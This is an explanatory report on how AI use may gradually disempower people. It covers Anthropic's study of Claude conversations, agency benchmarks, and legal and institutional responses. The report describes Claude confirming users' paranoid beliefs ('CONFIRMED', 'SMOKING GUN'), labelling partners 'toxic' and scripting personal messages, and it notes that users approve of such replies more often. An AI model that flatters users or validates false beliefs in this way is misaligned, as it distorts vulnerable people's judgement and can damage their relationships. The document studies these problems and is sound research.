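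| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Severe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude lets a mistaken statistic pass | Claude validates a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | User occasionally asks Claude's opinion on values | User regularly has Claude decide what is right or wrong | User systematically hands over moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 |
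| Action distortion | User wants direction on minor decisions | User regularly hands over significant but isolated decisions | User hands over many decisions across different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Opus also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI system as an authority (some users called Claude "Master"), emotional attachment to it, dependence on it for daily functioning, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis or social isolation.

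To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus matched the label exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is accurate enough to find patterns, but the severe rates remain uncertain because severe cases are so rare that one-level errors can change their rate substantially. Moderate reality distortion potential is about five times as common as severe. If Opus wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the cases it called severe. Other errors lower the count. In a separate test, the screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one kind of potential. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

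### Rare overall, common in relationship advice

Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common of the three kinds, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe user vulnerability appeared more often, in about one in 300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

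Rates varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on society and culture or on healthcare and wellness, and below 1% of those on software development. Software development made up about 40% of all Claude use, which partly explains why the overall rates are low.

Where Claude risked distorting someone's view of reality, it usually did so by agreeing with what they already believed, and rarely by making things up. Users who suspected that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them got replies like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and came back with more elaborate suspicions. The most common subject was another person's thoughts or feelings. In the value judgement cases, users asked who was right in a quarrel and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic".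 In the action cases, it wrote complete romantic messages, including emojis, and told users how many hours to wait before sending them.

Anthropic describes the problem as these users voluntarily giving up their judgement and Claude doing what they asked. The conversation summaries support this, since users rarely pushed back. But Anthropic can change how readily Claude goes along with such requests.

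All four amplifying factors were associated with higher rates of disempowerment potential. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same model rated both the factors and the disempowerment potential from the same transcript, and it may well have given alarming-sounding conversations high scores on everything.

### Who regretted it

Opus also checked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. It found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in ten of those with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. It found actual action distortion in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in fifty of those with moderate or severe action distortion potential. It found no actual value judgement distortion.

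Sharma and colleagues point out that these are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice has little reason to return to the same conversation and say so. However, they could check the classifiers for actual harm against only a handful of known cases, and they found none for value judgements.

The clearest regret came from people who had sent partners, exes and relatives messages that Claude drafted or coached. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", and some reported that the other person had blocked or rejected them. People who had adopted false beliefs mostly showed no regret. Some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of a conspiracy theory, and most still believed it. Researchers who look only for regret will therefore miss false beliefs that people still hold.

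### The rise during 2025

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, Sharma and colleagues studied change over time using 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, mostly after May 2025, but stayed below 10%. Sharma and colleagues consider several explanations for the increase.

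- Personal topics became more common among rated conversations. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics.
- The people giving ratings may have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users click to complain about them, and emotional conversations become a larger share of what is left.
- Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude or asking its advice.
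- The models changed. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months, and a new model alone would have produced a sudden jump.

Sharma and colleagues think that several of these were probably at work and do not attribute the rise to any one of them.

### What happens if developers train on ratings

Users gave a thumbs up to about 80% of all rated conversations. The approval rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, across all three kinds. When there were signs that users' actions or value judgements had actually been distorted, approval was well below the overall rate, but it remained above that rate when users had come to believe something false.

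Timing could explain part of the higher approval. Users approved of 76% of rated conversations in October 2024 and 84% a year later. Conversations with disempowerment potential also became more common over that year, so they come disproportionately from months when users rated everything more generously. If all of them had come from the month with the highest approval, timing alone would have put their approval rate about four percentage points above the baseline. Sharma and colleagues found this higher approval across topics, but that does not rule out a timing effect.

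Approval matters because developers use it in training. They commonly build a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce replies it scores highly. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models would encourage disempowerment. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, kept the 360 most likely to get one, and generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from samples of increasing size, which approximates training the chatbot more and more heavily on the preference model's scores.

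Anthropic's preference model, which the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, showed little preference for or against disempowering ones. If 8 of the 32 replies to a prompt were disempowering, a model with no preference either way would choose a disempowering reply a quarter of the time, however many replies it had to choose from.

Using this preference model in training would therefore probably not make the problem much worse, but would not remove it. Training on raw thumbs-up data might be more harmful. The evidence is limited, since the prompts were artificial and the grading model sometimes gave different grades to replies with no apparent difference. Developers also train on much besides human ratings, including written principles.

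One remedy is to reward support for autonomy directly. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) proposes a score that goes up when a reply is helpful and supports the user's autonomy, and down when it risks dependency or coercion. The system drafts several replies and sends the one with the highest score. It outperformed systems trained in the ordinary way on example replies or people's preferences, partly because it chose its replies using the same score that measured its success. A pilot study with human raters gave some independent support.

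### Testing the assistant

Conversation data mix the model's behaviour with the user's, whereas a benchmark sends every model the same messages, so any difference comes from the models. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours they think support human agency, which they define as the capacity to shape one's future deliberately through action. AI models wrote and filtered the test messages, 500 for each behaviour. OpenAI's o3 graded the replies, starting each at ten points and deducting points for specific faults.

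| Behaviour | What the user does in the test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
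| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting unusual values, with 25.1%. Newer models were not consistently better. Several of the latest scored 62% to 81% on clarifying questions, much higher than most older ones. But on social boundaries, Claude 3.5 models scored 89% to 94% and Claude 4 models only 12% to 24%. This drop gives some limited support to the idea that changes in the models contributed to the rise that Sharma and colleagues found after May 2025. The support is limited because the test covers a single reply to a proposed relationship, and the rise also affected factual and moral questions.

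A high score is not always desirable, because an experienced user may know that a question is vague and still want the model's best guess. Sturgeon and colleagues accept this and advise developers not to train for higher scores. People also disagree about what supporting agency looks like. When 468 people rated a sample of the replies, agreement between one rater and the average of the others was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while agreement between o3 and the average human rating was 0.58.

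Each test also consists of a single message, while many of the severe cases in the Claude data developed over dozens of exchanges. The work on autonomy and dependency in supportive dialogue uses longer conversations.

A chatbot can also fail its user without being sycophantic. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) tested 18 models on 230 requests for advice and had people score the replies. It looked for "goal displacement", which includes sympathising with someone without telling them that their plan cannot work, and offering solutions to someone who asked only for comfort. In one group of complex scenarios with little pressure on the model to agree, 35.0% of replies were sycophantic but only 7.5% displaced the user's goal, and the two were only weakly related. A model that was never sycophantic could therefore still displace users' goals. Anthropic also calls reducing sycophancy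 "necessary but not sufficient", because users contribute to the problem by handing over their judgement.

### Teaching the user

If users are part of the problem, teaching them might help. Komissarov's *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) compares eight goals from his AI courses with the patterns Sharma and colleagues found. The most important goal is calibrating trust, which means deciding whether to accept an AI system's output, check it or consult a human expert. Students learn to treat a birthday poem as low risk and a clause in a legal contract as high risk. Other goals include recognising confident errors, understanding roughly how the systems work and knowing which tasks not to give them.

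Komissarov's method draws on inoculation theory, which holds that people resist persuasion better after meeting a weakened form of it. Research on misinformation gives this idea some support. About 5.4 million YouTube users saw 90-second videos about manipulation techniques, and those who watched became better at spotting the techniques. Without reminders, though, such effects start to fade after about 13 days. Komissarov argues that a warning is not enough and that students need to be fooled by an AI system. One of his students asked an AI for feedback on a statistical method and got lavish praise, but a classmate immediately found a basic flaw. After that, the student asked what was wrong with an approach before asking whether it was good.

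The course had 57 students, no control group and no validated before-and-after measure, so it cannot show that the teaching worked. Komissarov also made the comparison after reading the study, and admits that almost any two lists can be made to match if they are abstract enough. He says the course does little about attachment and dependency. Lessons in checking answers will help less when someone has come to Claude for reassurance and doesn't want to check.

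### Lost skills and fewer options

Situational disempowerment leaves out much of what people might mean by losing power. Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill only if a person needs it to see the world accurately, know what matters to them or act on their values. Losing the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining GPS is harmless on their definition.

Other research suggests that people can lose more than the skill itself in such a trade. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) cites a study by Dahmani and Bohbot in which people who had relied more on GPS over their lives had poorer spatial memory when they had to find their way unaided. A three-year follow-up found the same relationship. Somebody with a working GPS may never notice the loss, but it would matter if the service failed or if they had to judge whether a route was sensible. *HumanAgencyBench*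 treats encouragement to learn as part of agency, which is the opposite of Sharma and colleagues' position.

The definition also does not cover a shrinking range of options. A person can understand the world, know her own values and act on them, and still have few ways to get what she wants. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-day diary study of ten knowledge workers who often used chatbots and agreed to go without them. The interruption exposed gaps in how they did their tasks, but working by themselves led them to reclaim professional values. It also showed how far using AI had become an inescapable norm at work. Ten people are too few to show how common this is, but the study illustrates how someone might lose the practical option of working without AI while remaining clear about their preferences.

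### From one person to a whole society

Sharma and colleagues explain how these individual effects could lead to gradual disempowerment. They argue that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with autonomous AI systems. If the AI distorts what those teams value, and the teams still win because they are faster or more capable, more and more economic and cultural work will stop reflecting human values. The argument depends on each of these steps.

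1. *AI distorts what some individuals believe and do.* The Claude data provide direct but limited evidence. They contain signs of actual distortion in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and no comparison with what the same people would have done after asking a friend.
2. *It also happens in work and public life.* The evidence here is uneven. Rates of moderate or severe potential were below 1% for software development, and a chart from Anthropic puts them at about 1.2% for business and finance and 3% for legal and government topics. The highest rates were in relationships, where commercial competition matters least. The 5% for society and culture is more worrying, because people's views on those subjects affect how they vote.
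3. *The distortions push in the same direction.* The Claude study did not measure this, but Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions in people's texts.
4. *Teams with distorted values outcompete people working alone.* This is conjecture. *HAS-Bench* (2026) measures how much a simulated human partner adds to an AI agent, which is a different comparison. A test of the argument would have to compare the team with a person working alone, and check whose values its work expressed.
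5. *Economies and cultures then stop responding to people.* This is also conjecture, and testing it would require indicators for whole institutions.

The direction of the distortions matters more than their number. Suppose a million people use AI to write public comments on the forest, half for protecting it and half against. If the AI reverses the position in 5% of comments on each side, the total is still 500,000 to 500,000. If it reverses 5% of only the comments for protection, the result is 475,000 for and 525,000 against. No study has yet measured this kind of drift across a population in ordinary use. Counting flagged conversations could not detect it, because the rate could be low even if every error favoured the same side.

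Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. A worker whose AI system always gave her accurate facts and never influenced her values could still lose her job to it, along with her wages and her ability to strike.

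## Can legal and social limits keep AI from running key institutions?

A law might protect a worker from losing her job to AI, either by keeping AI out of her line of work or by requiring a person to decide whether to dismiss her. Kulveit and colleagues suggest limits of both kinds, along with restrictions on AI systems owning assets, taxes on AI revenue, and social norms against AI that nobody can hold to account. Legislators have already passed versions of several of these measures, mostly for reasons unrelated to gradual disempowerment, and those laws give some idea of how the proposals might fail.

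### Requiring a person to decide

The most detailed rule of this kind is in the European Union's AI Act. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it, and halt them with a stop button or similar control. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match could lead to someone being detained.

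The oversight duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect six days earlier, postponed it. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for uses like hiring and exam scoring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay has only given the EU more time.

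Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a person *can* override the system. It sets no minimum time for a decision and no standard for how many errors the overseer should catch. An overseer who understands the software and knows about automation bias might well satisfy it while approving 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. A commentator in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea, when reviewers often cannot tell how a model reached its result. Regulators could make the duty stricter by requiring overseers to pass a test of whether they catch planted errors.

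California has gone further in one respect. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that forbids employers to rely solely on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone (*Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections*, 2026). *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (Maxwell, 2026) describes it as the first US ban on AI-only firing decisions. The word "solely" weakens the law, because a manager who reads an AI system's recommendation and clicks "approve" has arguably made the decision. The law also governs how an employer dismisses a worker, so a human manager can still replace her whole department with AI. However, another part of the package makes employers disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, which would give researchers data they now lack.

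### A review that loosens on schedule

Mandatory review wastes the most effort where AI is already good at the job. Legislators can address this by specifying in the rule when the review ends. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI system issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can prescribe only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the damage from a mistake.

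If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 error-free cases, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. A mistake that affects one patient in a thousand would still have about a 60% chance of not appearing in those 500 cases. A more cautious rule would tie each step of the schedule to the error rate as well as the number of patients, and would bring back full approval if the weekly samples got worse.

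This is a sensible way to decide whether a machine can prescribe acne cream, but it does not fully protect against gradual disempowerment, because an error rate does not measure whether people could take the work back. A hundred pilot programs could each pass their test and together leave a state with too few physicians who still practise the skill. A legislature could add a second condition for the last stage, such as requiring that enough physicians can still do the work unaided.

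### Keeping AI out of a field

The European Commission's *AI Act* also lists nine practices that are banned outright, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Human approval does not lift these bans, so an official cannot make a social scoring system legal by approving each score. But the bans target abuses, so an AI system that competently drafts a ministry's entire budget breaks none of them, even though it may displace far more human judgement than an emotion detector.

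California's new rule for lawyers comes closer to what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. It bars lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. If they obey, people keep the work and the skill. But clients pay for the extra hours, and anyone who can afford only an AI-drafted brief may get none. The rule will also be hard to enforce because a finished brief does not show whether a person or AI wrote it.

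California chose a milder approach for doctors. Its new laws protect clinicians' right to use their own professional judgement when AI tools are used in a patient's care. Hospitals remain free to use AI, and the laws protect doctors who disagree with it, but this only helps if doctors still have the time and confidence to disagree.

### Owning property and holding office

An AI system with its own money could gain influence by hiring people, funding campaigns and renting computers to run more copies of itself, without asking anyone's permission. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems may effectively own themselves.

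By June 2026, at least nine US state legislatures had introduced or enacted laws denying AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho enacted one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. A Kentucky legislator announced another proposal in September, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

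These laws restrict ownership indirectly, because generally only legal persons, including companies, can own property. A bill in Ohio would explicitly deny AI systems legal rights as spouses, managers or property owners, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump’s Opposition*.

Companies provide an easy way around these limits. Suppose a company owns a warehouse, and its only human director has promised the investors to do whatever an AI system recommends. The AI system owns nothing and has no job title, but it decides what happens to the warehouse. A ban on AI systems holding public office would have the same gap, because an elected minister can ask an AI system which laws to pass and then introduce them in her own name.

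The liability provisions may matter more. Ohio's bill aims to end "the AI did it" as a legal defence (Evans, 2025, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*), and the Kentucky proposal would stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability. The warehouse director would then have to answer for decisions he had merely signed, which gives him a reason to read them first. If the decisions are too many or too complicated for him to check, this works less well and he mainly serves as somebody to blame.

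The Regulatory Review calls the personhood laws premature and too categorical, given how little anyone knows about AI consciousness. Ohio's bill, for instance, declares AI systems "nonsentient" for all legal purposes. A legislature that only wanted to protect human influence could forbid AI systems to own property without deciding whether they are sentient.

### The token tax

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and AI companies commonly bill by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose adding a percentage tax to that bill. The tax would go to the country where the customer is, so an AI company could not avoid it by moving its data centres, and countries without AI companies would also receive some money.

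Irwin and colleagues want the tax because governments now get much of their revenue from labour. They use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of GDP:

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as the tax rate rises. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the ceiling is about 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income, and falls below 10% when capital's share rises to 90%.

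The cloud company that runs the model would count the tokens and report the tax due. AI companies could cheat, for instance by splitting the same text into tokens differently or by concealing the tokens a model uses for hidden reasoning. Irwin and colleagues therefore propose three stages of auditing.

1. The cloud company checks the AI company's reported count against its own records, without looking inside the model.
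2. If that fails, the AI company pays a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. Norway has used a similar approach against tax evasion.
3. If that fails too, the AI company must show outside auditors how the model generates its output.

They concede that the first two stages are still unsolved research problems. For now, only the third would work, and AI companies have the most reason to resist it. A company that runs a freely available model on its own computers has no cloud provider to count its tokens. For this case, Irwin and colleagues suggest research into an international registry of advanced chips and ways to monitor the hardware itself.

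The token tax would apply only to final consumption, so it would cover a consumer's chatbot subscription but not a chatbot that one business sells to another. This follows a standard argument that taxing what businesses buy from each other distorts production. A firm could therefore replace its accounts department with AI and pay no token tax. Yet Irwin and colleagues present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, and they say robot taxes are meant to remove the incentive to choose machines over workers.

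The tax would raise little at present. Even a 10% tax on all US AI output would have raised about $25 billion in 2025, or less than 0.1% of GDP, based on Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of that output. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax anyway, before AI revenue removes their incentive to look after citizens.

- *The tax would discourage innovation, or drive AI companies abroad.* They suggest exempting small firms and phasing the tax in only once AI profits reach transformative levels.
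- *Cheap AI would spread further and benefit more people.* They again propose waiting for a threshold, and argue that unemployment and inequality would do more harm than higher prices.
- *The United States or China could block it.* The US threatened tariffs against countries that refused to drop their taxes on digital services. A coalition with a market as large as the EU's would be harder to intimidate.
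- *It would be a bureaucratic nightmare.* They accept that the costs would be significant but expect the lost revenue to be much larger.
- *A tax on computation would be easier to audit.* They reply that if a model became twice as efficient, a tax on computation would halve while the number of tokens stayed the same.

The reply about computation does not fit their own design, which defines the token tax as a percentage of the price. If the model costs half as much to run and competition forces providers to pass the saving on to customers, token tax revenue halves too. A fixed sum per token would avoid this. The replies about innovation and cheap AI also change what "early" means, because the law would pass now but raise most of its money later, giving AI companies years to lobby for its repeal.

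### Would the government still need its citizens?

A government that depends on AI taxes has less reason to listen to its citizens. A tax on final consumption may not prevent this, even though somebody has to buy the AI services. Suppose the government pays a citizen $1,000 a month and she spends $100 of it on AI services. A 10% tax returns $10 to the government, so if it stopped paying her, it would lose $10 and save $1,000. The other $990 has to come from people or companies with their own money, and the government has more reason to listen to them.

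Spending the money differently could help more. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using AI taxes partly to subsidise human participation in key sectors. A hospital that employs nurses because of a subsidy still depends on them, and they can still strike, but the government created that dependence and can end it in the next budget. Irwin and colleagues list AI sovereign wealth funds among the measures that could supplement a token tax. If citizens personally owned shares in such a fund, the government would have to seize their property to cut off that income, which is harder than reducing a benefit. This protection would depend on property rights holding, which Duvenaud doubts.

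### Norms and cultural rules

Social norms can limit the use of AI without inspectors to enforce them. Readers might abandon a newspaper that let AI choose its front page, and a judge who copied her verdicts from a chatbot might lose her colleagues' respect. But norms fail when nobody can see that they were broken, and AI can change them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that some people are already trying to reduce the stigma against romantic relationships with AI systems.

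Some laws now regulate this part of culture. In October 2026 New York enacted a law that bans companion chatbots from using a dozen defined "unsafe" features with anyone under 18, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January. The state attorney general can sue, and the penalties may include damages, shutting down the chatbot and destroying data. The law is specific enough to enforce, but it covers only children and one kind of product.

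*Memetic Capture*, by Subramanyam Sahoo, proposes a much broader system in which governments would track four things: how much popular culture people make, how far people choose what gets distributed, how much people interact with each other compared with AI, and how diverse AI-made culture is. Companies would report their large AI systems' contribution every quarter. If any of the four fell by more than a set number of percentage points within 12 months, regulators would have to investigate, and the companies would carry the burden of proof. Citizens' assemblies chosen by lot, with guaranteed places for minority cultures, would set binding standards. New kinds of cultural AI would need approval before release.

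The 12-month trigger can miss slow declines, which is a flaw in a response to gradual disempowerment. If the threshold were ten points, a measure could fall by nine points a year for five years, 45 in all, without setting it off. A fixed minimum would catch this. Sahoo proposes one for diversity, and would have assemblies review their standards when any of the four measures crosses a warning level. It is harder to establish how much any one company contributed to a change such as teenagers talking to each other less.

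Sahoo argues that people cannot reliably recognise cultural disempowerment because culture shapes the values they judge it by. This is also a problem for his assemblies, whose members live in the same culture and would have to set good standards before it had changed their values much. The assemblies' power to approve cultural products in advance would also appeal to any government that wanted to control what people say. For cross-border content, he proposes an international body that could recommend moratoria, but countries could ignore its recommendations.

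### When breaking the rule pays

Companies will have a reason to evade any limit that costs them money. Suppose a firm can earn an extra $10 million a year by illegally handing a decision to AI, and the fine is $20 million. A firm that cares only about expected profit will obey if the expected fine is at least as large as the gain, so regulators have to catch at least half of all violators. If better AI doubles the gain to $20 million, they have to catch every violator, and if the gain is any larger, the fine is too small to deter the firm even when detection is certain.

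Making the firm hand over its illegal gains as well as the fine helps a lot:

| Annual gain from breaking the rule | Detection needed: $20 million fine only | Detection needed: fine plus surrender of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 25% | 20% |
| $10 million | 50% | 33% |
| $20 million | 100% | 50% |
| $30 million | No rate is enough | 60% |

The maximum fine under the AI Act can be less than a company saves by illegally delegating work to AI. For breaches of developers' and users' duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For small firms, it is whichever is lower. Authorities can consider what the company gained when they set the fine, but they can't exceed the maximum. If a company with a turnover of €1 billion spends 40% of it on wages, and illegal delegation cuts its wage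 bill by a tenth, it saves €40 million a year and faces a fine of at most €30 million. Repeated fines would change this result, as would an order to stop, like the shutdowns that New York's law allows.

Real companies also care about their reputations, and many obey laws that they could profitably break. But as AI improves, companies gain more by breaking limits on its use, while the fine stays the same unless the legislature raises it. Violations may also become harder to detect, because employees are best placed to report them and companies will have fewer employees.

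### Rivals abroad

A country that enforces its limits perfectly still has to compete with countries that have none. If two economies start out the same size, and one grows at 2% a year because it restricts delegation to AI while the other grows at 4%, the second will be about 62% larger after 25 years. It can then spend more on its military and offer better terms to companies that relocate. Voters in the first country may start to think they can do without the limits. Supporters of the EU's delay were already talking about protecting Europe's competitiveness before the oversight duty took effect.

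International agreement would remove some of this pressure, and the US and China made a small move towards it in November 2026. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Even if both governments meant it, a human could be "involved" only through a 72-second review. The agreement Bessent described also covers only military decisions, not courts, ministries or companies.

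Limits on AI are also hard to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares AI with nuclear weapons. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors measured neutron emissions to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. No comparable measurement shows whether an officer chose a target or merely accepted one that an AI system had chosen. Private companies also drive AI development, and the technology can change faster than diplomats can negotiate.

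### How much time limits can buy

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that limits will mostly serve as stopgaps. Douglas calls red tape against gradual disempowerment "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term". He thinks much depends on finding barriers that are useful, feasible, and clear enough for officials to apply.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, also by Sahoo, estimates the length of the delay. In his simulation, governments neglect slow problems for visible crises, hand more decisions to AI because human deliberation looks inefficient, and lose the expertise needed to take those decisions back. Without countermeasures, they pass the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. Procedures that let people contest AI decisions, together with guaranteed attention for high-impact problems, extend this to 25 to 35 years.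 These estimates deserve little weight because nobody has data on such governments to calibrate the model. The simulation does illustrate how a right to appeal can become useless once nobody has the expertise to exercise it.

Sahoo proposes instead to make government deliberately inefficient. Prevention agencies would get constitutionally protected budgets that only a supermajority could change, so that a crisis could not drain them. People would have to deliberate over certain high-impact decisions, even where AI decides better, so that they don't lose the ability through disuse. Capital controls and restrictions on corporate political speech would make it harder to turn economic power into political power. These measures address the spread of misalignment between systems more directly than Article 14 does, but they would be very hard to pass, especially in the United States, where the constitution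 protects much corporate political speech.

The inefficiency of these limits also harms people. If an AI system misdiagnosed 1% of patients and doctors misdiagnosed 3%, a rule that left every diagnosis to doctors would cause 200 extra errors for every 10,000 patients. People who cannot afford a lawyer or get an appointment with a dermatologist lose the most from bans on AI doing that work, while the professions that lobby for the bans keep their fees. Some legal remedies do not restrict AI. One proposal, for example, would require AI companies to let outsiders fine-tune their models.

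Limits are easiest to defend where a mistake would be hard to reverse and people would struggle to regain control, as with policing, courts, elections and military command. They are harder to defend for decisions like prescribing acne medication. Even in the stronger cases, keeping the limits means giving up more benefits as AI improves, so people would have to use the extra years to learn how to steer institutions even when AI does most of the thinking.

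## Can AI tools help people coordinate and decide together?

If legal limits mostly delay disempowerment, people could use the time to improve how they steer institutions. Kulveit and colleagues ask for faster democratic procedures, conditional prediction markets, and tools for cooperation and bargaining. Douglas adds AI mediators better than any human, arbiters whose neutrality anyone can verify, ways to prove a fact without revealing the private data behind it, and information synthesis on a very large scale. He expects progress on these to make new kinds of governance possible.

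Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the improvements have to come before it is obvious that institutions gain nothing by listening to people. He conceded that the general aim is hardly neglected, since nobody opposes better institutions. But he thinks too few people start from the assumption that people might otherwise lose control altogether and work out how to design institutions that use language models.

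### Forecasts that depend on a decision

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if some event happens. If a contract trades at 30 cents, the traders collectively think the event is about 30% likely. A conditional market estimates how likely an event is if a particular choice is made. Suppose a government is considering a subsidy for firms that keep human staff. In one market, traders bet on whether unemployment will exceed 8% in two years if the subsidy passes. In another, they bet on the same outcome if it is rejected. Anyone can compare the two prices before the government decides. Once it does, the organisers cancel the trades in the market whose condition did not come true and refund the traders.

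The comparison can mislead. Suppose the subsidy has no effect on unemployment. There is a 50% chance of a recession, and the government will pass the subsidy with 80% probability in a recession and 20% otherwise. Unemployment will exceed 8% with 60% probability in a recession and 10% otherwise. Well-informed traders would price the contract at 50 cents if the subsidy passes and 20 cents if it fails, because the subsidy is more likely to pass in a recession. A voter could easily conclude that the subsidy destroys jobs. Organisers can avoid this by choosing who gets the policy by lottery, but that is easier for a pilot in a hundred towns than for a national law.

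The refunds also make manipulation cheap. A company that opposes the subsidy could buy contracts in the first market until the price implies that the subsidy would be disastrous. If the government drops the plan in response, the company gets its money back. Traders who notice the distortion have little reason to correct it, since they profit only if the subsidy passes.

AI could supply forecasts without a market. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. He notes that hiring a team of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A residents' association that could never have afforded such a team can afford to ask an AI system.

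The evidence for parity between AI and human forecasters comes mainly from ForecastBench and Metaculus's tournaments. On ForecastBench, several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. Metaculus's tournaments are less open to this objection because people and machines forecast the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question in summer 2026, a difference well within chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

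Some ForecastBench questions come with a current market price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no forecaster, human or AI, clearly beat that price, so a program that copied it would have done about as well. This matters for gradual disempowerment because nobody runs a market on most of the relevant questions, such as whether a court will still overrule ministers in 2040.

Alexander lists conditional forecasts first among the open challenges for AI. They are hard to grade because only one of the two conditions comes true. An AI system that has learned which events tend to go together could also repeat the traders' mistake about the subsidy.

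### Testing forecasts against the past

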